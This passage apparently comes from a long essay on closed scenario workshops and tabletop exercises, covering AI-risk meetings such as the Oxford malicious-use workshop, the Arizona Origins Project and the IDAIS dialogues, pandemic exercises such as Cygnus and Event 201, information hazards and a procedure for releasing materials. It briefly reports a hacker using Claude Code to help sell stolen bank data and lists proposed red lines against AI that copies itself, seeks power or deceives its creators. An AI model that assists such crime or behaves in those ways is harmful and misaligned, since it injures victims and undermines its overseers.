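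Lawson also compares the exercises to marketing aimed at Congress. Curi's report partly supports this comparison. It says the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that the companies want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. But the companies held the exercises in private, which is unusual for marketing.

Thirty years of false alarms are also evidence against forecasts of a high annual risk. If there had been a 10% chance of a cyber catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through 30 years without one would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who thought the danger was that high. With a 1% chance every year, it would have been 74%, so the quiet period is very little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. AI may also have changed the odds.

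A real case in Curi's report supports each side a little. A hacker from China allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to attack South Korean financial organisations. The hacker stole data from tens of thousands of bank customers and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help in finding places to sell it. AI has already helped one person do serious damage to banks, which makes Lawson's comparison with thirty years of fiction look too dismissive. But data theft is a familiar crime, and far less severe than customers losing access to their money or a city losing its water. The insiders' forecast runs until October 2027, so it is too early to judge.

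### Rehearsing a danger that nobody has proved

Lawson accepts that planning for an uncertain future is worthwhile, and its expected benefit often exceeds its cost. Atlantic Storm cost $250,000. A similar exercise that reduced the damage from a $10 billion disaster by 1%, or $100 million, would be worth its cost even if the chance of the disaster were only 0.25%. Green's role-play experiments suggest that an exercise may also show how the people involved would react to one another, even if it doesn't show how likely the crisis is.

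This argument only covers preparations that do little harm. After 2001 the American government ordered 209 million doses of smallpox vaccine, which cost money but could be stored without hurting anyone. Vaccinating people in advance made sense only if an attack was likely enough, because the vaccine itself can cause serious harm. Similarly, a company can rehearse a blackout without knowing how likely it is, but a legislature deciding whether to halt the development of new AI models needs an estimate, which the rehearsal cannot provide.

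### What organisers can do about it

The easiest safeguard is to state the assumptions. *Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019) describes the epidemic model used in Event 201, a pandemic exercise in October 2019 that later attracted conspiracy theories. The description now carries a notice that the model cannot be applied to the real coronavirus outbreak because its inputs differ from what doctors observed. Such a warning is useful to anyone who reads it, but Dark Winter's "highly speculative" caveat suggests that many people will hear the number without the warning.

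Running variants is better because the results then show the uncertainty. Meltzer (2001) described a smallpox model that let users easily change the transmission rate and the number of people infected at the start. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* argues that such tests make a model's caveats precise and show which unknowns matter most. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* notes that smallpox models with different assumptions led to widely different policy advice. If the Dark Winter players had seen the chart for three infections next to the one for ten, they would probably have asked which was right.

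Recording probabilities separately from the story has the best experimental support. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, 31% made this error. Asking for a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage reduced the error rate to 25%, and making both changes reduced it to 11%. Organisers could copy this almost exactly by asking each participant, before the discussion, to imagine 100 countries in the position the scenario describes and write down how many would reach each step and how many would reach the end. Participants should also estimate the chance of the disaster by any route, and check that their estimates for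 mutually exclusive futures add up to no more than 100.

There is less evidence that inviting a sceptic to write a scenario helps. It should offset the tendency of stories to favour plans that work, since a sceptic can describe how the attack fails. Lane, for instance, could have written a Dark Winter in which hospitals isolated the first patients and the epidemic died out by February. But Tetlock's exercises suggest that a second vivid story may raise the total probability participants assign, leaving them too confident in both stories. Participants therefore need to give separate probabilities to the sceptic's version and to everything neither writer thought of.

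## What follows a workshop

Organisers often judge a workshop by what came after it, such as a paper two participants wrote together, new research a donor funded, or a rule a government adopted. But experts and officials would have done much of their work in the following year even without the workshop. Crediting the workshop for an outcome requires a record that would look different if the workshop had never taken place.

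### Four kinds of result

The most common results of a workshop are new contacts, research agendas (lists of questions researchers should work on), public statements, and rules or institutions, and each needs a different kind of record.

| Result | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts and joint work | The partners had never met, and their first messages mention the workshop | Two participants later wrote a paper together |
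| Research agenda | A draft from before the workshop, with notes or votes that explain the changes | The agenda thanks the participants |
| Public statement | Officials cite it, or use its unusual wording in their own documents | Officials praise it |
| Rule or institution | Drafting papers show that officials changed their plans because of the workshop | The rule came later and covers the same subject |

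The 1975 Asilomar conference is easy to link to a policy decision, because an official committee adopted its statement the next day. A link between the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur and the treaty on missile defence is harder to establish, because the treaty came eight years later.

Contacts are harder to trace to a particular workshop than they seem, because people in a small field keep meeting each other. At least ten of the 29 participants in Arizona had been at the Future of Life Institute's conference seven weeks earlier, according to the programme and group photograph that Conn published. At least 16 of the 36 people at a workshop in Oxford that February had also been at the conference. If two of them later worked together, more than one meeting could have led to it.

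The game Intelligence Rising shows how hard it is to trace an idea to a workshop. Shahar Avin, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page all attended the Oxford workshop five months before they first tried out the game. They may have had the idea there, but Avin's institute and Cotton-Barratt's had organised the workshop together, so they probably had plenty of other chances to talk.

### The AAAI panel and Puerto Rico

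The AI meetings go back to 2008, when Eric Horvitz set up a panel on long-term AI futures as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He chaired it with Bart Selman, who later chaired the war session in Arizona. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. Its members were generally sceptical that people would lose control of AI, but they wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable.

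The panel's clearest result is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which Horvitz and his wife funded in 2014. The study publishes a report on the field every few years and traces its origin to the panel. The link is unusually direct because Horvitz had also chaired the panel. It is weaker evidence that the panel's discussions mattered, since Horvitz cared enough about the subject to start the panel and might have funded the study without it.

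In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter on research priorities for making AI robust and beneficial. The letter mentions the AAAI panel only as an earlier response to the same concerns. In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) notes that the institute deliberately launched its letters with media fanfare. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research the same month as the conference, and the institute invited proposals.

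The grants left a better record than the letter. Conn describes a two-day workshop in January 2017 where about 25 people gave talks on their grants, on subjects including teaching machines human values, verifying software, and law and ethics. One of the speakers was Wendell Wallach, whose grant had helped pay for the Hastings Center's three workshops on AI safety.

A donor can find out what a grant changed by following the applicants who did not get one. The institute funded 37 projects out of roughly 300 applications. If most of the rejected teams did their research anyway, the grants made little difference. The institute does not seem to have published such a follow-up, and even a good result would show the effect of the money, not of the conversations in Puerto Rico. Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014 and might have paid for research without going to a conference first.

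### Two workshops in eight days

The Oxford workshop took place on 19 and 20 February 2017, and the Arizona workshop began on the 24th. Miles Brundage and Avin chaired the Oxford workshop, which was about how criminals, terrorists and governments might deliberately misuse AI. As Brundage, Avin and colleagues report in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. Small groups then discussed what attackers might do, and then how to stop them. On the second day some participants met again to choose priorities, and they agreed that the subject needed a research agenda.

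Brundage, Avin, Dario Amodei, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jaan Tallinn are on the lists for both workshops. All of them except Tallinn also co-wrote the report that came out of Oxford. Despite this overlap, the dates and documents don't support the conclusion that one workshop led to the other.

The Oxford workshop came too late to shape the plan for Arizona. Krauss and Huggins sent out the Arizona scenarios and team lists when it was nearly midnight in Oxford on the second day of the workshop there. The five could still have repeated arguments from Oxford in Tempe. The Arizona workshop had more opportunity to influence the Oxford report, which took another year to write, but Brundage and colleagues mention that workshop only briefly, as another recent effort at red teaming.

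The two sets of documents have a lot in common. Arizona State University's briefing book and the Oxford report cite at least five of the same works, including a study of automated phishing on Twitter and one of forged video. Both also add the same note, "registration required for download", to a reference on Russian ransomware. Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write both the Arizona text containing that reference and the Oxford report, so one of them may have reused his notes. CSER also thanked the Future of Humanity Institute, its partner in organising the Oxford workshop, for input to the scenarios CSER sent to Arizona. The similarities therefore most likely arose because the same people were preparing for both meetings at once.

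### Did the Oxford workshop change anything?

Brundage's dissertation describes what happened before and after the workshop, which makes it possible to test whether the workshop produced the report and whether the report changed what AI researchers do.

The project was well under way before the workshop. In 2016 the organisers asked experts which of several possible workshops they would find most useful. The options included deliberate misuse of AI, international cooperation on AI, and the overlap between AI and cybersecurity. Many of the experts thought misuse was important, and they generally agreed that there was little useful writing about it. Brundage and Avin then wrote a framing document that set out possible types of misuse, and revised their ideas after comments from participants and outsiders.

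The workshop still added a lot. When participants voted on defences, they were nearly unanimous about some and deeply divided over others, and Brundage and Avin used the results when they began writing. Sixteen of the report's 26 authors had been at the workshop. The authors sent drafts to everyone who had attended and to other specialists, and they published the report on 20 February 2018, exactly a year after the workshop ended. Without the workshop, Brundage and Avin would probably have written something on the subject, but with fewer authors and different priorities. The priorities in the framing document clearly differ from those in the report.

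The report's effect on behaviour is more doubtful. It recommended that AI researchers take misuse seriously when choosing what to work on, and suggested exploring limits on openness, such as assessing the risks of some research before publishing it. Comments on the drafts had shown that such limits would be controversial, because AI researchers are used to publishing almost everything.

The report's website received more than 70,000 visits, and journalists paid particular attention to the parts on cyberattacks and fake news. This attention does not show that the report had influence, and Brundage himself wrote that the discussion "did not apparently influence publication norms or other behavior directly". He had led the project and had reason to claim success, which makes his judgement more believable than most organisers' verdicts on their own workshops. Around the time the report came out,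 people had begun to put other people's faces into pornographic videos, and Brundage admitted that the workshop had not considered that anyone might do this for revenge.

Publication norms began to change faster in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text. OpenAI withheld the full version at first because people might use it for disinformation. Other developers then adopted parts of this approach. GROVER's developers, for example, also released their similar program in stages.

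Brundage credits the change to GPT-2, because it gave researchers a real program to argue about. The Oxford workshop may also have had an indirect effect. Brundage co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, and Amodei and Jack Clark, who had also attended the workshop and co-written the report, worked at the company. They had thought about misuse before they had anything dangerous to release. But they may have gone to Oxford because they were already worried, in which case OpenAI might have held the program back anyway. Internal emails or drafts could settle this if they showed staff using the report's arguments to decide what to release.

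The workshop deserves credit for much of what is in the report and possibly some for OpenAI's decision about GPT-2. An evaluation that stopped after a year, as many do, would have ended too early to include that decision. But a longer wait also allows more time for other possible causes to arise, and by 2019 there were several.

### What became of Arizona's hopes

There is no public trace of the single-scenario workshops that Lawrence Krauss talked about in TechCentral's report. He stopped directing the Origins Project in 2018, which may be part of the reason.

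John Launchbury had hoped for an agreement on cyberwar, but four months after the workshop, a United Nations group of government experts on the subject failed to agree on a final report. He was also concerned about autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a binding treaty.

A treaty would have been weak evidence of the Arizona workshop's influence, because the talks had begun three years before it met. Better evidence would be a diplomat who had attended the workshop in Tempe, or a treaty clause that a blue team had proposed there. Experts can also reach negotiators more directly. Heather Roff, who took part in the Oxford workshop, had written a briefing paper for delegates to a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2016.

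CSER's interest in the overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity fared slightly better. A year later, Brundage and colleagues made learning from the cybersecurity community one of their four research priorities. But participants at an Oxford workshop had discussed the same overlap a few days before the Arizona workshop, so the priority may not have come from Arizona. CSER had also hoped for regulation in finance and healthcare, but no rule in either field seems to credit the Arizona workshop.

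### A research agenda from 2026

A more recent workshop, with a narrower aim, brought together 22 experts to work out what methods for AI *risk modelling* still lack. Risk modelling means tracing the steps from something an AI system can do to the harm it might cause, and estimating how likely and how serious each step is. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models requires developers to use "state of the art" methods for this but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the workshop, sorts the open questions into five groups: how to structure a risk model, how much it should cover, what evidence to use, how to test it, and who should be in charge of it.

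Most current models treat their uncertain quantities as independent, which is convenient but rarely right. Suppose an attack requires an AI system to find a flaw in some software and then exploit it, and each step has a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. But a system that is good enough to find the flaw is probably also good at exploiting it. If it exploits the flaw in 90% of the cases where it finds one, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. The number of possible links between quantities grows quickly, since *n* quantities form *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

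Jackson and colleagues attribute some points in their agenda to the workshop's experts, such as the broad agreement that tests of AI abilities should fit a particular risk scenario. For many other points, they combine the discussion with literature reviews and their own later analysis. They also compare two leading methods, both developed by people who co-wrote the agenda. A third method, which they call "robust and defensible", comes from another co-author. This overlap is hard to avoid, because the people who know a new field best have usually built something in it. But it makes it difficult to tell whether the workshop changed the organisers' list or only approved it. The organisers could show this by publishing the list they had before the experts arrived.

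Brundage tried a different check after a scenario-planning workshop he ran with Lauren Keeler in June 2017. He searched two influential analyses of AI policy, one from the White House, for risks that his participants had discussed. Neither contained the word "terrorist" or much about criminal misuse apart from cybersecurity. This is an easy way to find out whether a workshop has produced anything new, though two documents are a small sample and a participant may have published the idea elsewhere.

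It will be even harder to tell whether anyone acts on the agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, also covers risk analysis and how to assess the danger that people lose control of AI. If governments fund more risk modelling next year, the reason could be either document, or that European developers need the methods to comply with the code. Funders could make the agenda's influence easier to trace by naming it, and preferably the particular question, in their calls for proposals.

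### Signed statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are designed to end in a public statement. They bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (both 2024) and Shanghai (2025). Some scientists have signed several of the statements. Yao signed the first three, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

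In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI development. They said nobody should build systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' announcement, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That does not commit the officials to anything, and the announcement does not name them or mention any promise.

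Scientists at the Venice meeting discussed how to enforce the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces their statement, which suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. Developers would have to show their domestic authorities that their systems would not cross lines such as those from Beijing. This is good evidence that one meeting influenced the next. It doesn't show whether the meetings influenced governments, although the scientists also presented the Venice statement to former heads of state. A database entry for IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) lists it as "enacted" on 8 September 2024, which could mislead readers, because the scientists only issued the statement that day and it bound no country.

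Ya-Qin Zhang, a professor at Tsinghua University, has made the strongest claim about the dialogues' influence. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him as saying that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a source for their policies and regulations. He is in a position to know, but he was also one of the four people who convened the Venice meeting, and he did not name any of the regulations. If he had named one, readers could compare its wording with the statements and with earlier drafts.

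The Beijing meeting did not necessarily lead to the commitments and company policies that followed it. In May 2024, two months after the meeting, 16 AI developers made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement. Companies then published frameworks listing the dangerous abilities that would make them pause or add protections, much like a set of red lines. But Anthropic had already published such a policy in September 2023, before the first dialogue met. Jackson and colleagues also begin their history of AI thresholds with Seoul rather than Beijing.

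The Shanghai meeting, in July 2025, was about misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. It is the latest meeting IDAIS lists, and there is no sign of a 2026 meeting or of an official response to the Shanghai statement. Officials may well have responded in private, as they did in Beijing, but outsiders would then have to rely on the organisers' account.

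## How workshop materials are made public

Outsiders have to judge a closed workshop from what its organisers release, which is often a short summary. The organisers usually have much more material on file. Some of it would help outsiders, but releasing all of it could harm participants.

### What a workshop leaves behind

| Material | Who gains if it is public | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
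| Briefing book | Specialists who can check the steps, and other organisers who can reuse the scenarios | Possible victims, if it contains a workable attack |
| Participant list | Readers who want to see which experts were missing and who had a stake in the outcome | Junior officials, and people whose governments dislike such meetings |
| Slides | People who could not attend | Speakers who showed unfinished work |
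| Notes | Researchers who study how people change their minds | Anyone who admitted a weakness or tried out a bad idea |
| Results | Officials and the public | People who depend on a system with a weakness that nobody has fixed yet |
| Game rules | Teachers, and critics looking for the assumptions that decide the outcome | Future players, who lose the surprises |

Organisers can publish participants' names or describe the speakers they quote, but doing both risks revealing who said what. Three of the 29 participants in Arizona worked for government or military bodies. If the organisers had published both the participant list and a remark by "an official", readers would have known that it came from one of those three people, and the officials' colleagues could probably have guessed which one.

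### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* in 2011 for a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as a workable method of attack. He distinguished several kinds. Detailed data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough to set people working on it. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also be hazardous.

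Workshops are quite likely to create this last kind. Suppose 30 security specialists take 20 known ways of blacking out a city and vote on which would be hardest to stop. All 20 methods were already public, but the ranking is new and would be useful to an attacker.

Details of a vulnerability would help defenders as well as attackers, so organisers have to ask who could act on them sooner. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, and security researchers commonly give it about 90 days before they publish. Replacing a vulnerable part in every electrical substation might take ten years, which is a reason to keep the details private for longer.

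Embarrassment is not an information hazard, but organisers can easily mistake one for the other.

### A summary under the Chatham House Rule

On 26 March 2025, CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. About 30 people attended under the Chatham House Rule, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

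CIGI published a summary in 2026. It contains the main messages, a set of scenarios adapted from the background paper that participants read beforehand, and an appendix on what participants said about each scenario. Participants could comment on a draft.

Reusing the background paper is a good idea. It was finished before the discussion began, so publishing it breaks no confidences, and it lets readers see what the participants were responding to. But the published scenarios must have been updated after the workshop, because they discuss what would happen if AI stopped improving in 2026 and cite research that came out months after the event. Readers can therefore see only roughly what the participants saw. CIGI could have avoided this problem by also posting the original paper.

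The appendix is fairly candid. Some participants thought that a superintelligent AI under China's sole control would be "the worst thing that could possibly happen". When somebody asked what would happen if political changes in the United States affected its alliance with Canada, some suggested hoping to be on its good side. The appendix protects the speakers by leaving out their names, but a foreign diplomat may well take such remarks as a sign of what Canadian officials think, since their government co-hosted the event. Other readers can't tell whether a remark came from an intelligence officer or somebody from an AI company.

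Caveats also get lost when other people cite a summary. CIGI wrote that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility of human-level or superhuman AI within five years. It had chosen the scenarios to illustrate neglected risks, not because they were the most likely, and it warned that the contents did not necessarily reflect every participant's view. In a commentary that August, Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) wrote that the exercise had "concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". This is close to what CIGI wrote, but it omits the word "possibility" and the other caveats. Organisers should expect readers to reduce their main finding to one sentence, so they should write one that is accurate on its own.

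A quicker route is to let a journalist attend. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes another AI meeting in Ottawa, which its reporter attended at the British High Commission under the Chatham House Rule. The organisers then have no draft to correct, and the journalist chooses what to emphasise. BetaKit led with the experts' fear that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

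### After-action reports

An *after-action report* describes what participants did in an exercise and what the organisers concluded from it. RAND publishes these reports on its AGI exercises. They are most useful when readers can tell the observations from the conclusions. For example, another note-taker could confirm that the players asked three times who controlled the vaccine stock, but "the government needs a vaccine coordinator" is the organisers' opinion, and there may be cheaper ways to solve the problem.

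Workshop reports often leave it unclear how much the participants agreed on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), published about six months after the institute's workshop on AI and nuclear command, credits the participants with identifying the risks and opportunities "together". More than 60 people attended for one day and spent part of it in separate groups, so they probably agreed on less than the word implies.

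### Closed review, then a public conference

Some organisers publish in a scientific journal, which is slower but gives outside experts a chance to object. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* (Schreijer, 2026) describes two Dutch tabletop exercises about a bird flu outbreak that makes children severely ill. Biomedical and social experts first wrote their advice separately and then worked in mixed groups, where they argued at length about closing schools. The article reports that the mixed groups exposed blind spots and fostered mutual understanding. It also explains that the researchers reached this conclusion by sorting the notes and earlier interviews into themes, so readers can see that nobody tested the participants' understanding directly. The exercises took place in April and May 2024, and the article appeared in August 2026.

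The most famous case of closed review is the nuclear winter study. In the early 1980s, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the land below. For many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, their model showed land temperatures falling to between −15 and −25°C.

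Before publishing, they presented a draft in April 1983 at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where other physical scientists checked it for mistakes. Biologists then considered what the cold and darkness would do to crops, animals and people. This order made sense because the biologists' work would have been wasted if the temperatures had turned out to be badly wrong. A public conference followed in Washington on 31 October and 1 November, and *Science* published a paper on the climate and another on the biology on 23 December.

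Sagan did not quite keep to this order. On 30 October he described the findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country. Millions of people could read the conclusion almost eight weeks before specialists could read the full papers. Critics took this as a sign that he cared more about disarmament than about science.

The review also had limits. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not properly include the warmth that oceans supply to the land. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a three-dimensional model, though later models have again found severe, long-lasting cooling after a large war. The reviewers in Cambridge could catch errors in the calculation, but they could not have produced a better climate model at a meeting. Most scenario workshops give reviewers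 even less to check, because they produce arguments instead of calculations.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, British ministers and officials spent three days rehearsing the later stages of a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which also involved the health service, eight local emergency forums and six prisons. Public Health England, a government agency, wrote a report that listed 22 lessons and concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared for a severe pandemic. Every participant received the report and its annexes, and local bodies received a shorter version, but neither version was released to the public.

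That changed during the Covid pandemic. In April 2020 Moosa Qureshi, a doctor in the National Health Service (NHS), requested the report under freedom of information law and then went to court. On 28 April the *Sun* ran two pages based on a leaked copy, and on 7 May the *Guardian* put the report online with personal information removed.

The leak was not very surprising, given how many people had the report. If 200 people hold a document and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

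A week after the *Guardian* published the report on Exercise Cygnus, officials sent the health secretary advice that the public inquiry into the pandemic later released. The advice, *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus* (Dodds, 2023), set out four risks of publishing. Ministers needed privacy while they worked on the lessons. Reading about extreme measures for influenza might confuse or frighten people during a different pandemic. Publication would increase the pressure to release reports on other exercises, some of which concerned deliberate attacks. It might also damage public confidence, though Dodds noted that this was not a legal reason to refuse.

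Only the second risk concerned possible harm to the public from the report's true contents, and Dodds thought a clear explanation of how the two diseases differed would reduce it. Government lawyers put the chance of losing a legal challenge under the freedom of information law at 50 to 70%. The officials considered publishing only a summary, but expected this to increase demand for the rest. They recommended releasing everything and warned of at least a day of bad headlines.

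The department took another five months. According to the timeline by Cygnus Reports, Qureshi's campaign, the department postponed its decision four times before the Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, ordered it on 28 September to answer within 20 working days. It published the report on 20 October and said it had been cautious because publication might have harmed the response to Covid. Dyer reported in the *BMJ* that Qureshi dropped his court case. According to *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus Report* (2020), by his solicitors, Leigh Day, the document was identical to the one the *Guardian* had posted in May. By then the secrecy protected almost nothing, and many people on social media saw it as another case of the government hiding things.

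Leigh Day's *Exercise Cygnus documents finally disclosed following ICO complaint* (2021) describes two other papers that had stayed secret and probably mattered more. One was a plan for choosing which patients to treat if hospitals were overwhelmed, based on their chance of survival and the years of life that treatment would save. Qureshi thought most of it would have applied to Covid, and complained that frontline doctors never received it. The government could have sent them the plan without publishing it. A government might reasonably hesitate to publish such a plan during a pandemic, since sick people might read it and stay at home.

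The other paper was about care for elderly and disabled people. Qureshi noticed that it left out the danger of sending infected hospital patients to care homes, and that it suggested putting extra beds in each room, which could spread a disease faster. If the department had published the paper before the pandemic, somebody might have pointed out these problems in time.

In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* proposed that, unless national security prevents it, governments should publish a report within three months of the end of an exercise and, within six months, a plan for who will do what in response. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the British government said it would aim to publish reports on its top tier of exercises within three months but might need up to 12.

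The promise soon applied to a much larger exercise, Pegasus, whose three main days were in September and October 2025. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) announced that live participation was over and that findings would follow, but it also said that a further phase, on recovery, was planned for 2026. It is therefore unclear when the three months began, and a calendar date chosen before the exercise would have been harder to extend. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on early findings and promises the full report in "winter 2026". If that means the winter that began in December 2026, the report will appear at least 13 months after the last main day.

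### Crimson Contagion

The United States had a similar leak. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) simulated an influenza pandemic in which 110 million Americans fell ill. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019), dated October, is marked for official use only on its cover. *The New York Times* obtained a draft in March 2020. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, Pulse Uganda's reprint of the Times story, reports that federal agencies had argued over who was in charge, and that states and hospitals had struggled to find out what equipment was available. An NPR interviewer said these problems were now public for the first time.

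HHS sent its final reply to a freedom of information request for the report in September 2020, more than four months after the request and six months after the leak (HHS, 2020).

Under the British inquiry's three-month rule, the findings would have come out by the end of November 2019, about a month before the world heard of Covid. A few weeks would not have been enough time to fill the stockpiles, but the hospitals that could not find out what the stockpiles held would at least have known to ask about them.

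### What became of Arizona's materials

Lawrence Krauss said in March 2017 that the Origins Project planned to make materials from the closed sessions public, according to *AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)* (2017), New Equipment Digest's reprint of the Bloomberg report. No slides, notes or results from the sessions appear to be public. CSER posted a short note with a few general lessons and a link to Bloomberg's article, and some participants gave interviews.

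The public does have the paperwork from before the sessions. On 21 February 2017, Krauss forwarded Jeffrey Epstein the planning email, with the briefing book and participant list attached. The briefing book later appeared in separate releases of Epstein's files by the Justice Department and the House Oversight Committee.

Readers can therefore study the questions in detail but know very little about the answers, nearly the reverse of what Krauss had promised. Arizona State University's briefing book warned that forged audio and video could destroy people's reputations and allow new forms of blackmail. The warning was only a few lines long, but without the delay in publication, it might have led somebody to foresee the use of fake pornographic videos for revenge, which the Oxford workshop had missed.

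### When publication backfires

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held a pandemic exercise called Event 201 in New York. The players discussed a fictional coronavirus that spreads from pigs to people and kills 65 million in 18 months. The organisers streamed the exercise live and put the videos online. When a real coronavirus appeared in China about ten weeks later, many people took the videos as proof that somebody had planned the pandemic.

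The Johns Hopkins centre replied on 24 January 2020 that it had made no prediction and had said so during the exercise, and that its invented virus differed from the real one in the features that determined the death toll. This was true, but the reply could do little about short clips that spread without the explanation. Some came from the exercise's mock news broadcasts, which the organisers had made to look real.

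In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held an exercise with the Munich Security Conference about a fictional strain of monkeypox engineered by terrorists. In the scenario, the virus killed more than 270 million people. The organisers published a report that November. The fictional outbreak began in May 2022, the same month that British authorities reported the first cases of a real international outbreak.

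The organisers replied that the scenario was fictional, that experts had known about the danger of monkeypox for years, and that they had no reason to think anyone had engineered the real virus. They also did not expect the real virus to spread as fast or kill as many people as the fictional one. They had set the outbreak in an invented country, Brinia, but this evidently did not prevent suspicion. The exact date probably mattered more, because it made a coincidence look planned.

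Such coincidences are almost bound to happen, because organisers hold many exercises and choose diseases that experts already consider dangerous. If each exercise has only a 1% chance of closely resembling a real event within a few years, the chance that at least one of 100 exercises will do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People make videos about the exercises that resemble a real event, not about the rest.

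Because the Event 201 videos were already public, anyone who checked could see that the organisers had called the scenario fictional from the start. Secrecy would not have protected them better. If the videos had leaked in February 2020, the organisers would have had to explain both the coincidence with the COVID-19 outbreak and why they had hidden the videos.

### A release procedure

Organisers could avoid most of these problems by deciding before the workshop what to release. The procedure would consist of consent, removal of names and attack details, outside review, a fixed release date and a label.

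Organisers have to get consent to publish before the meeting. The invitation can ask separately about each person's name, employer, slides and unattributed remarks, so that people can decline one without declining all. The Future of Life Institute used a similar arrangement at its January 2017 conference, which Conn called a "FrieNDA", a friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement. Asking afterwards works less well if the organisers need everyone's permission for a joint document. If each of 29 participants is 95% likely to answer an email asking for permission, the chance that all of them answer is 0.95²⁹, or about 23%.

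The organisers then remove names from the notes, along with job descriptions that fit only one or two people. They can still publish the participant list if the participants have agreed. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation* has an appendix naming the people who took part in its AI project. Attack details need more thought. The organisers can replace a paragraph with a sentence such as "the red team found a way to avoid detection", so that defenders learn that a problem exists and can ask for the rest in private.

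Reviewers who did not attend the workshop should check the public version. One should know enough about attacks to judge whether the text would save an attacker time, and another should know the field well enough to notice mistakes. The organisers should let them recommend restoring material as well as cutting it.

The invitation should state the publication date. The scenarios are written before the meeting, so the organisers can publish most of them the day after it ends. Publishing the results within three months of the meeting seems reasonable. If one part needs longer, the organisers should publish the rest on time and announce a new date for that part.

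The label marking a scenario as fictional should be hard to remove. Government Technology describes a Crimson Contagion document with the word "exercise" in giant letters across every page. A video would need the word on screen throughout. Organisers should state on the label that the events are invented and not meant as a forecast, and they should avoid exact dates and real culprits in the text. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the British government used a virus from a fictional island for Exercise Pegasus. No label will convince everybody, so it also helps to have a public page ready that lists the assumptions and the reasons for choosing them.

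### The procedure applied to Arizona

Arizona's organisers could have applied all this to their six scenarios in February 2017. The table lists the changes they might have made.

| Scenario | Change before release | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | None | A market regulator |
| Democracy, information and identity | Check or remove the claim about American elections | An election researcher |
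| War and peace | Make clear that the named contributors are not forecasting a war | A former early-warning officer |
| Cybersecurity | Shorten the account of how the weapon hides and spreads | Two security researchers |
| Goals and side effects | Replace a real company with an invented one | A data-centre engineer |
| Deep societal influences | Remove the years and the name of a government department | A doctor and a disability group |

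The financial text could have been published unchanged because it mentions only well-known kinds of cheating. Any new method of avoiding detection raised in the session would have needed a separate check.

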